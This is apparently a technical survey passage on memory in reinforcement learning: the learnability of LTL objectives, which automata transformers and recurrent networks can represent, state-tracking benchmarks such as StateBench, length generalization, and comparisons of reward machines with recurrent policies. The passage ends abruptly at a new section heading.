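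*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL objective is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has either satisfied or violated it. "Stay safe for 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal", "always stay safe" and the coffee formula are not.

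Their central example has a starting state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p on each try, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which. If it repeats the right action forever, it reaches the goal with probability 1. If it repeats the wrong one, it ends up in the trap with probability 1. Until it has seen at least one exit, it can only toss a coin, so the number of samples N must satisfy

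N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, that means about 230 samples if p is 0.01 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Any N the designer chooses will be too small if p is low enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

A deadline removes the difficulty because the rare transition then hardly affects the agent's chance of success. If the agent has only 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right action reaches the goal with a probability of about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most that much. Without a deadline, the same choice determines whether the agent ever reaches the goal.

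Safety has the same problem. An action that keeps a decoration intact with probability 0.999999 at each step will almost always pass a short test. But the decoration survives a million steps with probability only 0.37, and over an endless run it breaks with probability 1. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives, because an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can turn the best policy into one that is certain to fail.

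They also show that discounted rewards are not a faithful substitute for an LTL objective. Suppose one door opens at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams for good, while another opens with probability 0.001 on each try and never jams. The second door is better for "eventually get through". But with a reward of 1 for getting through and a discount factor of 0.99, the first door is worth 0.9 and the second about 0.09. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 makes the second door worth slightly more than the first, but a door that opened more rarely would need a factor even closer to 1. Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of reward machine and discount factor works for every set of transition probabilities. So the policy that maximizes discounted reward on the product may not maximize the chance of satisfying the formula.

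None of this favours learned memory, because the theorem of Yang and colleagues covers every learning algorithm, including those whose policies use the whole history. The difficulty comes from the objective and the unknown environment. More compute can generate more samples in a simulator, but no fixed number is enough for every p.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) replaces discounted rewards with the long-run average reward. It proves that a reward machine can then preserve the optimum for any LTL objective, if the machine can read the environment's states and actions as well as the labels. An algorithm can learn such objectives in the limit, but not within a bounded time.

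*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in stages, assuming that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. With probability 1, every policy it produces after some finite stage is optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown environment, so an engineer cannot tell when training has passed it. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) gives a method that converges without estimating the transition probabilities, for environments in which the agent must eventually reach an ending. An engineer who needs a guarantee by a given date still has to add a deadline to the task or know something about the environment, such as a lower bound on its transition probabilities.

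### What "exact" means

After any sequence of events, however long, an automaton is in the state that its transition table prescribes for the events it received. This guarantee requires no training and no assumptions about probabilities.

The automaton's guarantee does not extend to the policy trained on top of it. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, converges to an optimal policy on the product of the environment and the automaton if it stores the values in a table and tries every action in every pair of environment state and automaton state infinitely often. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network to handle large environments, lose this convergence guarantee.

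A learner can settle on a suboptimal policy even when it stores its values in a table and its reward machine is correct. One method in the same paper learns a separate skill for each transition in the reward machine, such as "get coffee", and rewards each skill for finishing quickly. In an office with two coffee machines, the agent therefore learns to go to the nearer one, even when going to the other would make the whole trip shorter.

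## Which automata a neural network can represent

A network with learned memory can be as exact as a hand-written automaton only if some setting of its weights encodes the same updates. Whether such a setting exists depends on the kind of network. Researchers study this question through state tracking, the task of finding a system's current state from its starting state and a sequence of updates.

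### State tracking as a word problem

Each event defines a function from an automaton's states to its states. In the coffee task, "coffee" sends u₀ to u₁, "office" sends u₁ to "accept", and each leaves the other states unchanged. A sequence of events also defines such a function. "Coffee, then office" sends both u₀ and u₁ to "accept", while "office, then coffee" sends u₀ to u₁. The functions defined by all sequences of events form a finite monoid under composition. The word problem is to find the single function that a given sequence defines. Applying that function to the starting state gives the current state.

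Some monoids make the word problem much harder than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which introduces the StateBench benchmark, sorts monoids into four levels by what a program may do to its variables.

| Level (algebraic name) | Programming example | Task example |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once (r-trivial) | let x = 4, never changed | Has the robot broken a decoration yet? |
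| Overwriting (aperiodic) | x = 4, later x = 2 | Which room did the latest order name? |
| Self-reference (soluble) | x = (x + 5) mod 12 | Is this the third delivery since the last recharge, if the robot recharges after every third? |
| Swapping (general finite) | (x, y) = (y, x) | Five cups trade places. Which one hides the ball? |

Each level contains the ones above it in the table. The coffee task is at the write-once level because its automaton never returns to a state it has left. The cup game is at the most general level only with five or more cups. With four or fewer, a combination of counters and overwritable variables can reproduce every shuffle.

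The levels come from a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. It shows that any finite automaton can be broken into a chain of simple components, each of which reads the events and the states of the components before it. Write-once automata need only latches, which change only once. Overwriting needs flip-flops, which hold the last value written. Self-reference also needs counters modulo a prime number, and the top level adds groups of permutations that no chain of counters can simulate.

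### Why LTL stops at overwriting

LTL over finite sequences defines exactly the automata of the overwriting level. In such an automaton, once any stretch of events has repeated enough times, another repetition makes no difference. For example, the formula F(press ∧ X F(press ∧ X F press)) means "at least three presses", so presses after the third change nothing. A longer formula can set a higher threshold, but for every formula there is a number of presses after which one more makes no difference.

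"Press the button an even number of times" never settles in this way, because every press changes the answer. A reward machine handles it with two non-terminal states, "even" and "odd", and each press switches the machine between them. If a bell ends the task, it moves the machine from "even" to "accept" with a reward of 1, or from "odd" to "reject" with a reward of 0. A third non-terminal state would let the machine count modulo 3, and with enough states it can track the five cups.

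Objectives written in LTL therefore never produce an automaton above the second level. A network that can represent every overwriting task can represent the memory needed for any LTL objective, even if it fails at the harder puzzles researchers often use to compare architectures.

### What each architecture can represent

Which automata a transformer can represent depends on how precisely it stores numbers. With fixed precision, each number has the same number of bits regardless of input length. Mixed precision removes this limit for the attention average. With logarithmic precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, so an input of a million steps needs about 20 bits per number, enough to index each step uniquely. Gated DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network that can overwrite stored values.

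| Architecture | Automata it can represent at every length |
|---|---|
| Transformer, fixed precision | Write-once |
| Transformer, mixed precision | Write-once and some overwriting |
| Transformer, logarithmic precision | At most self-reference, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | All overwriting and some self-reference |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | All |
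| Ordinary recurrent network (LSTM, GRU) | All |

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, explain the first row by what a transformer stores. A transformer adds a key and a value at each step and cannot remove them, so the automaton that describes it cannot return to an earlier state. Logarithmic precision helps because it lets attention pick out the most recent write by its position and count events. A few more layers can then turn the count into a remainder. In this way, an idealized transformer that attends only to the best-matching steps can represent every automaton at the self-reference level. Whether a transformer with standard attention can do the same is an open question.

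In Gated DeltaNet, each step multiplies the part of the memory stored under the current key by 1 − β, where the network computes β. This factor is an eigenvalue of the update. With β = 1, the step erases the old content and can write a new value in its place, so the memory works as a flip-flop. With β = 2, the factor is −1, so each button press flips the sign of the stored number, and the sign shows whether the number of presses is even or odd. Many versions of the design restrict β to at most 1, which rules out sign flips.

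Even then, rounding can make the even–odd task solvable. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gives an update without negative eigenvalues that, when the hardware rounds each product to two decimal places, changes the stored pair (0.12, 0.15) to (0.11, 0.16) on one press and back on the next. In exact arithmetic, the second press would change nothing. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that such details explain some apparent contradictions in the literature on recurrent networks. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) reports a similar effect in attention, where adding floating-point numbers from left to right lets a fixed-precision transformer recognize some overwriting tasks. The first row of the table therefore holds only for certain ways of rounding and summing.

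A recurrent state is not enough to put a network in the bottom rows. S4 and Mamba, two popular linear recurrent designs, update each coordinate of their memory separately. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that they share the transformer's limits and cannot compose arbitrary shuffles. They are better at overwriting. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that such networks handle flip-flops easily.

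An ordinary recurrent network can represent any automaton if its update function is rich enough to copy the transition table, but it is slow to train because it has to process the events of a sequence one after another. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate that for sequences of 64,000 to a million tokens, an ordinary recurrent network would probably need 16 to 20 times as many sequential steps as a transformer, even on ideal parallel hardware. Gated DeltaNet and similar designs need about three times as many. This complicates the scaling argument, because transformers became dominant partly through their good use of parallel hardware, and they gained that advantage by giving up the step-by-step state that makes automata easy to represent. Designs such as Gated DeltaNet recover most of that state's benefit while keeping most of the parallelism.

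In reinforcement learning the agent may also have to infer the state from noisy observations, such as unreliable glimpses of the ball in the cup game. Zhao and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent memory can then hold the exact belief state, in logarithmic form. When two cups trade places, the memory swaps the two corresponding entries, and each glimpse adds its evidence to them. The eigenvalues of a swap all have magnitude 1, so old evidence neither fades nor grows. If the cups move unpredictably with a small probability of order ε, a related linear memory picks the wrong cup in a fraction of cases of order ε log(1/ε).

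### The conjecture behind the transformer limit

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ allows only simpler gates but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but no one has proved it.

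In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can compute only what is in TC⁰. The five-cup game is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if such a transformer solved it at every length, the two classes would be equal. The ceiling in the third row of the table and the proof that S4 and Mamba cannot compose shuffles both depend on the conjecture that the classes are different. The rows for fixed and mixed precision, the constructions for recurrent networks, and the equivalence between LTL and the overwriting level do not depend on it.

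### Ways around the limits

A network can avoid the depth limit if it grows deeper as the sequence gets longer. It can combine the updates from neighbouring events rather than track the state one event at a time. Eight updates combine into four, then two, then one function for the whole sequence, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that this works for every automaton, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length.

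A solution that uses far fewer layers than there are events is called a shortcut. For automata up to the self-reference level, the number of layers need not grow with the number of events. One layer is enough for the even–odd task, because attention can add up the presses and the rest of the layer can look up whether the total is even. Two layers can track a robot that moves left and right between two walls, however long the corridor is, by finding when it last reached a wall.

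The logarithmic-depth construction of Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each sequence length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes this restriction with a transformer that repeats the same block of layers more times as the input gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a model with 32 layers can recognize any finite-automaton pattern in sequences of up to 107 events, and one with 80 layers can do so for up to about 440,000. Each doubling of the length requires about four more layers. Making the model wider is much less efficient, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length. If an agent's episodes have a known maximum length, the designer can work out in advance how many layers are enough.

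A transformer can also write down intermediate steps, as language models do when they reason in text. After each event it writes the new state, and at the next event it needs to read only that state. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer can represent any finite automaton this way, using a number of written steps proportional to the input length. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Writing down the state reintroduces recurrence, which transformers otherwise lack, so the transformer has to process events one at a time.

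### Two nearly identical patrols

A task's level does not determine whether a transformer trained on short sequences will stay correct on longer ones, a property called length generalization. Suppose a robot patrols a corridor from a dock under one of two rules, where *a* is a step east and *b* a step west. The first rule, written as the regular expression (ab + bbaa)*, allows trips of one step east and back or two steps west and back. The second, (ab + aabb)*, allows trips of one or two steps east and back. Their automata look almost the same, and both are at the overwriting level.

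*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) uses these two patterns to show that earlier theory was incomplete. Its explanation uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how often a condition has held so far and compare the counts. Earlier work proved that, under an idealized form of learning, transformers length-generalize on exactly the tasks C-RASP can express.

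Under the first rule, a robot one step west of the dock must distinguish the way out from the way back. A program can do this by counting visits to each cell. Each completed western trip visits the near cell twice and the far cell once, so the near cell's visit count is twice the far cell's on the way back and one more than twice the far cell's on the way out.

The same approach fails under the second rule, because short trips also pass through the near cell. Compare two walks:

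- In *aabba*, the robot completes a long trip and then takes one step out.
- In *abaab*, the robot completes a short trip and is then on its way back from a long one.

Both walks have visited the near cell three times, the far cell once and the dock once, but the first robot may continue east and the second has to go home. By the criterion of Yang and colleagues, even a more elaborate counting program cannot follow the second rule for walks of every length. A robot could choose correctly by remembering the direction of its last step, but that takes a flip-flop, which C-RASP cannot express.

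The theory includes a test for whether an automaton is within C-RASP, which runs in time polynomial in the size of the automaton's monoid. Yang and colleagues checked the theory's predictions on 125 patterns, using transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 events and tested on sequences of up to 500. For each pattern, they plotted the best of several successful training runs. Accuracy stayed close to perfect on patterns within C-RASP, but on the others it usually collapsed soon after the training length. The networks had no positional encoding, the extra input that gives each step's position, so the results may not fully apply to transformers that have one. Still, a designer who has already written an automaton could run the test before relying on a transformer to learn the same memory.

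### Representable, learnable and correct at every length

A task is representable if some setting of the weights solves it. It is learnable if gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, finds such a setting. Even then, the network may be correct only on sequences like those it was trained on.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a task that transformers can represent but that the trained ones did not learn. The networks had to track 12 of the possible orderings of four objects, a task at the self-reference level. The 12 orderings fall into three classes of four. From the 17th event to the 100th, a trained transformer identified the right class 99.96 percent of the time but the right ordering only 24.98 percent of the time, as if it were guessing among the four. A network can work out the class, but not the ordering within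 it, from how often each update occurred alone. On a counter modulo 8, where order does not matter, the same architecture was right 99.26 percent of the time.

More training helped little. After five million updates on all 24 orderings of four objects, a transformer was reliable only for the first nine events. Some LSTMs and GRUs of matching size learned to track the exact order of five objects.

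These transformers had only a few layers, so their failures do not show that the tasks are unlearnable. Liu and colleagues trained networks of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, including one that tracks shuffles of five objects, and reached over 99 percent accuracy on every finite-state one. These results are the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable.

The networks were accurate only under conditions like those in training. On the even–odd task, accuracy fell when the total number of presses had been rare in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. A likely reason is that the network added up the presses and had memorized which totals are even. An LSTM trained on the same task stayed perfectly accurate, as did a transformer trained to write down the state after each event.

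There may be no way to calculate how long training sequences must be for a network to handle longer ones correctly. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal learner that sees every sequence up to some length and fits them all perfectly. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a length that guarantees correctness beyond it, even for C-RASP programs of depth two whose maximum size is known, or for the equivalent transformers. A computable bound exists for fixed-precision transformers, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program the network has to learn. Yang and colleagues add that the scaling laws that predict a language model's average error do not predict length generalization. In one of their examples, from Nogueira and colleagues (2021), models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters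 learned to add 15-digit numbers, but none could add 20-digit numbers.

Henry and colleagues show that, for fixed-precision transformers, lengthening the training sequences can be exponentially more efficient than adding more sequences. Short sequences may never reach the states where a wrong solution produces errors.

The corresponding bound for hand-written automata is small. Two four-state automata that accept different sets of sequences must differ on some sequence of at most six events. The coffee task's three propositions give about 300,000 label sequences up to that length, and a computer can check them all in seconds.

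## Experiments on state tracking as models and sequences grow

The StateBench benchmark tests whether networks learn to track state and whether they stay correct on longer sequences. It presents the same underlying sequence at four difficulty levels: write-once, overwriting, self-reference and swapping.

### How StateBench builds its tasks

A StateBench problem starts with 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables whose values the model is told. A list of updates follows, and the model has to work out the final values. The generator first makes a sequence at the swapping level, which mixes swaps with overwrites such as x = 37. It then derives the three easier versions by replacing updates:

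- For self-reference, each swap becomes an addition that produces the same value, such as x = x + 5 modulo some maximum.
- For overwriting, each swap becomes a plain assignment of the value it would have copied.
- For write-once, every update repeats the variable's starting value.

All four versions have the same number of variables and make updates in the same places, so any difference in accuracy comes from the kind of update.

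The two lower levels are easier than they sound. In the write-once version, each variable keeps its starting value. In the overwriting version, a model only has to find the last line that sets each variable. At the two higher levels, a final value can depend on a chain of thousands of updates.

### Networks trained on the task itself

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports training runs for six designs, each with 275 million parameters. The networks trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and were tested on sequences of up to 64,000, 250 times the longest training length. Some of the transformers had no position encoding, and others had rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that attention responds to the distance between two steps.

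| Architecture | Write-once and overwriting | Self-reference | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | Degrades just past 256 updates | Fails past the training lengths | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | Holds to about 10 times the training length | Fails past the training lengths | Not fully learned even at training lengths |
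| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Correct up to 64,000 | Correct up to 64,000 | Learned, but degrades just past 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Correct up to 64,000 | Correct up to 64,000 | Holds to about 10 times the training length |

The other two designs mixed attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

These results only partly match the theory. A fixed-precision transformer can represent every write-once task, yet the trained transformers lost accuracy on long write-once sequences. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can represent swaps at every length, but the solution it learned by gradient descent worked only up to a few thousand updates. The version without negative eigenvalues did better at self-reference than the theory guarantees.

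Smaller experiments had similar results. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), plain recurrent networks trained on 16 steps stayed above 96 percent accuracy at 64 steps on three small tasks, while other kinds of models fell to between 48 and 93 percent. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), which draws on more than 200,000 training runs, finds that transformers need very large amounts of data for simple state tracking, even at the lengths they train on. The networks that generalized to longer sequences were also the ones that reused what they had learned at one length when handling another, which an automaton does by design because its transition table is the same at every length.

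### Pretrained and frontier models

Few people will train a model on StateBench before using it, so the results for models pretrained on ordinary text matter more in practice. The benchmark presents each sequence in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions and people moving between rooms. For the pretrained models, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports the best score on any format, which overstates their typical performance.

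Two models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo-3 and a hybrid version with Gated DeltaNet layers, did well at the write-once level and reached about 90 percent accuracy at the overwriting level. Their overwriting accuracy was already falling at lengths common in their training data. At the swapping level, every pretrained model, including the hybrid, was at chance at every length, although the hybrid's architecture can in principle represent the task. Format also made a large difference, as small models were almost perfect on write-once sequences written as "magic numbers" hidden in a text but near chance on the same sequences written as spreadsheet instructions.

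The benchmark also covers four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well at the two easier levels but fell to chance at the two harder ones once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, or very roughly 400 to 4,000 updates.

Whether these models could run code matters a great deal. The models had to produce the final state, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* mentions no tools or code execution, so they presumably worked out the answer in text. The task is easy with a code interpreter, because one of the six formats is already close to a program and a few lines of Python would parse the others. The scores therefore measure how well a model tracks state in its own computation, and an agent that can write and run programs may do far better. Such an agent would still be using an explicit, exact program to track state,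 so its success would support using an automaton but weaken the case for having a person write it.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a network performs each update correctly with probability p, that errors are independent, and that nothing ever corrects them. The chance that the state is right after t updates is then pᵗ. For p = 0.9999 and t = 64,000,

0.9999⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ = e^(64,000 × ln 0.9999) ≈ e^(−6.4) ≈ 0.0017,

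or about 0.2 percent. An automaton that receives correct events makes no such errors at any length.

| Errors per update | Correct after 1,000 updates | Correct after 64,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | essentially 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 94% |

The table also provides the best argument for scaling. A model that improves from one error in 10,000 updates to one in 100,000 gains almost nothing on a short test, but its chance of completing 64,000 updates without an error rises from 0.2 to 53 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general form. If p is the model's accuracy per step, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is about ln s / ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches 1. A model's scores on short tasks can therefore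 improve slowly while the length of the tasks it can complete grows quickly.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a task in which a model receives one word per turn, looks up the word's number in a supplied list, and adds it to a running total. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and larger models had the same weakness. The formula is therefore too optimistic for models that answer directly. Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

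The assumption that errors are never corrected holds only for some tasks. If new values overwrite a variable every 100 updates or so, an error lasts only until the next overwrite. With one error in 10,000 updates, the current value is right about 99 percent of the time, however long the sequence. Swaps and additions carry an error forward indefinitely. StateBench measures this persistence as sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. Median sensitivity is 0.08 at the two easier levels and about 0.75 at the two harder ones. On swapping sequences, the trained networks did worse when sensitivity was higher.

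The coffee task has no such protection, although it belongs to the easiest level. Its automaton never returns to a state it has left, so if a network enters "has coffee" by mistake, no later event corrects the error. An agent that keeps its state in a hidden vector for 64,000 steps would need an error rate below about one in six million per step to have a 99 percent chance of avoiding any such error. That may be attainable when nothing happens at most steps, because at those steps the network only has to keep its memory unchanged.

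### Recurrent transformers and the form of the input

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested how far beyond its training lengths a transformer can generalize when it repeats the same block of layers. In the task, five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the network has to report who holds which ball at the end. The networks trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps and were given only the correct final arrangement. The recurrent networks applied their block once per swap, while the fixed-depth networks had separate weights for each layer.

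| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent (1 shared layer) | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Larger recurrent (4 shared layers, twice as wide) | 99.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |
| Larger fixed-depth (12 separate layers, same width as the larger recurrent network) | 38.1% | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The percentages count an answer as correct only if all five balls are right. On 20 to 40 swaps, enlarging the block that the network reuses helped a good deal, but adding separate layers did not help at all. On 40 to 80 swaps, every network was near chance. Running the block more often at test time gave a limited gain. In one mid-sized network, 25 percent more repetitions raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0 to 29.4 percent, but three times as many gave only 24.4 percent. No setting raised accuracy much on the longest sequences.

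The results in the table depend on how Jung and colleagues presented the swaps. Each swap was a single token, and the network had no position encoding. When they added the standard encoding, which gives every position its own fixed vector, the small recurrent network's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6 to 18.0 percent. The network had probably learned to process swaps using the position vectors from training, and the fifteenth swap has a vector that was not in training. Without the encoding, the network can still use the order of the swaps, since each step attends only to earlier ones. An encoding that repeats every two swaps avoids unfamiliar vectors. In a deeper recurrent network, it gave 27.3 percent accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps, compared with 19.3 percent without an encoding. An encoding that repeated every five swaps gave only 2.9 percent.

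When a sentence of several tokens described each swap, the network needed position information to tell which two names belonged together, and learned nothing without it. With position information, it was perfect on sequences of up to 10 swaps but scored 0.3 percent on sequences of 11 to 19.

The single-token format provides one clean symbol per event, as a labelling function would. The best result for learned memory in this study therefore relies on a part of the hand-written approach. An agent that receives camera images or sentences has to learn to recognise events as well as learn the transitions.

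A better training signal extends the range much further. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, modified a pretrained half-billion-parameter language model to repeat its middle layers. They trained it to hold the state after the first swap on the first repetition, after the second swap on the second, and so on. They also rescaled the internal vectors after every repetition to stop them from drifting. After training on up to 32 swaps, the model got the full arrangement right 95.5 percent of the time at 512 swaps. The same base model trained to write out every intermediate state was perfect at 32 swaps, but its accuracy fell to 35.6 percent at 64 and 0.8 percent at 512.

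If errors were independent, 95.5 percent after 512 updates would mean a per-update accuracy of about 0.9999, the figure used above. That estimate is too high for longer sequences. The model scored 99.5 percent at 256 updates, and a constant error rate would have given 99.0 percent at 512, so errors became more frequent with length in at least some of the six training runs.

A program that simulates the swaps produced the intermediate states in the training data, so the network learned from an existing exact tracker. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that needs only final answers and uses the model's predictions on shortened problems as targets for the full ones. On a related task with questions about one box at a time, this version reached 85 percent at 16 times the training length.

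Gradient descent may not be the only way to learn such rules. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a network that learns which local patterns never occur in solved examples, then adjusts its state until it contains none of them. After learning from strings of up to 40 permutations, it tracked strings of 1,000 exactly, while the transformers in the comparison got none completely right. This suggests that a model can track long sequences exactly without hand-written rules.

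### Whether larger models do better

Size helped most clearly in the running-total experiment. Sinha and colleagues compared models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, that had to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones stayed correct for many more turns. Even the best model's accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Reasoning helped far more than size. When models could reason before answering and received all the words at once, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added up 432. These scores are from 2025, and newer models can probably add up more.

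In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, Wei (2026) trained four small transformers on strings of up to 12 symbols to judge whether each string was a legal arithmetic expression. The three smaller models, with up to 58,401 parameters, fell to near-chance accuracy on strings of 50 symbols. The largest, with 165,953 parameters, kept perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. On this evidence, a small model's failure to generalize need not carry over to a larger one.

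However, the long test expressions had no nested brackets, and a three-state automaton can recognize legal expressions of that kind by checking that numbers and operators alternate. The same transformer scored 0 percent on a five-symbol string made of one symbol inside two pairs of brackets. After training on more nested examples, it could handle seven levels of brackets, but its accuracy on expressions of 1,000 symbols dropped to about 75 percent. Architecture also shifted the threshold. A network that repeatedly applies one learned rule to every cell of a grid reached 100 percent at 500 symbols with only 1,210 parameters.

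Increasing size alone has done little to help fixed-depth transformers track swaps. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary ones with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on sequences of up to 16 moves, and all of them scored near chance at 256 moves. With repeated layers and step-by-step targets, the same three sizes averaged 72, 58 and 81 percent. The best of three runs reached 100 percent at each size, so the averages mostly reflect how often training worked. The half-billion-parameter model was the most reliable, scoring 99 to 100 percent in all three runs.

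These results count against the expectation that a larger transformer will solve the problem, but they do not refute the scaling argument. Repeating a block of layers, or updating a running state as Gated DeltaNet does, is a general method that contains no knowledge of cups, coffee or invoices. The experiments support changing how a network computes, but do not show that anyone has to write down its states.

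### Objectives with only a few states

Yang and colleagues point out that an agent following a workflow can be seen as simulating it, since the agent has to track which step it has reached to choose the next. But the workflows people write down are very different from the hardest StateBench tasks. With 16 variables, swaps can produce about 21 trillion arrangements, too many to list in a transition table. The coffee task's machine, by contrast, has four states and changes state at most twice in an episode.

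The frontier models' failures are mostly irrelevant to objectives written in LTL, which never go above the overwriting level. The failures matter for a reward machine that counts in cycles, such as one that sends a robot to recharge after every third delivery, but only if the agent keeps the count in its own memory for hundreds of deliveries.

The good scores at the easier levels are also less reassuring than they look, because StateBench's overwriting tasks can be solved by looking up one line per variable. Even in the coffee task, the meaning of one event depends on another, since reaching the office counts only after reaching the coffee machine. Transformers that handle plain lookups can fail on longer chains of this kind, as the robot patrol with trips of one or two steps east showed. A designer who wants to know whether a model can follow a particular procedure would learn more from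 testing that procedure, at the length the agent will run it, than from the benchmark's average.

These experiments differ from reinforcement learning in ways that mostly favour the networks. Every experiment presented the events as text or symbols, and the training runs supplied correct answers. An agent that learns from reward gets a much sparser signal, and it may have to recognize the events from images. But it will usually meet far fewer events that matter, and these results give no reason to think that a recurrent policy must fail in an episode with three or four of them. The advantage of an exact automaton grows with the number of events. It is largest for a monitor that runs for months without a reset, where the automaton needs a few bytes of memory and one table lookup per event.

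## Experiments comparing reward machines with recurrent policies

Researchers compare the two kinds of memory by training two agents on the same task, one with a policy that receives the state of a reward machine and one with a policy that carries a recurrent state. In most of these experiments, a program learns the machine from the agent's experience, but people still choose the events, such as "coffee", and supply the labelling function. The results are therefore better evidence about finite-state memory built on events that people chose than about hand-written transition tables.

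### Three rooms and a hallway

Toro Icarte and colleagues published an early comparison of reward machines with recurrent policies in 2019 and extended it in *Learning Reward Machines* (2021). The comparison uses three tasks, including the cookie task. In all three, a hallway joins three rooms, the agent sees only the room it is in, and each move fails 5 percent of the time.

- In the cookie task, the agent has 5,000 steps in which to press the button and eat the cookie as often as it can.
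- In the symbol task, one room shows one of three symbols and sometimes an arrow. The agent has to find the same symbol in the room that the arrow points to, or in either of the other rooms if there is no arrow. It earns 1 for the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one.
- In the two-keys task, coffee lies behind two locked doors. Each door needs a different key, the agent can carry only one key at a time, and the keys start in random places in the other two rooms.

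These tasks are hard because the hallway looks the same on every trip, but the right way to turn depends on what the agent saw in the rooms.

The agent first moves at random. A search program then looks for the reward machine whose states best narrow down which events can come next. If an event occurs that the current machine does not allow, the program searches again. Whenever it finds a better machine, the agent relearns its policy from scratch.

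The agents with learned reward machines did much better on all three tasks than A3C, ACER and PPO, three standard learning algorithms that used recurrent networks as memory. In the 2019 version, the recurrent agents beat random behaviour but made little progress on any task. They also received the events from the labelling function, so access to the events doesn't explain the gap. The training signal might explain it, because the search program scores a machine by its predictions and so gets feedback from every event, whereas the recurrent networks learned from reward alone. In the two-keys task, that reward comes only at the end of a long series of correct moves.

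### Prob-IRM and recurrent PPO

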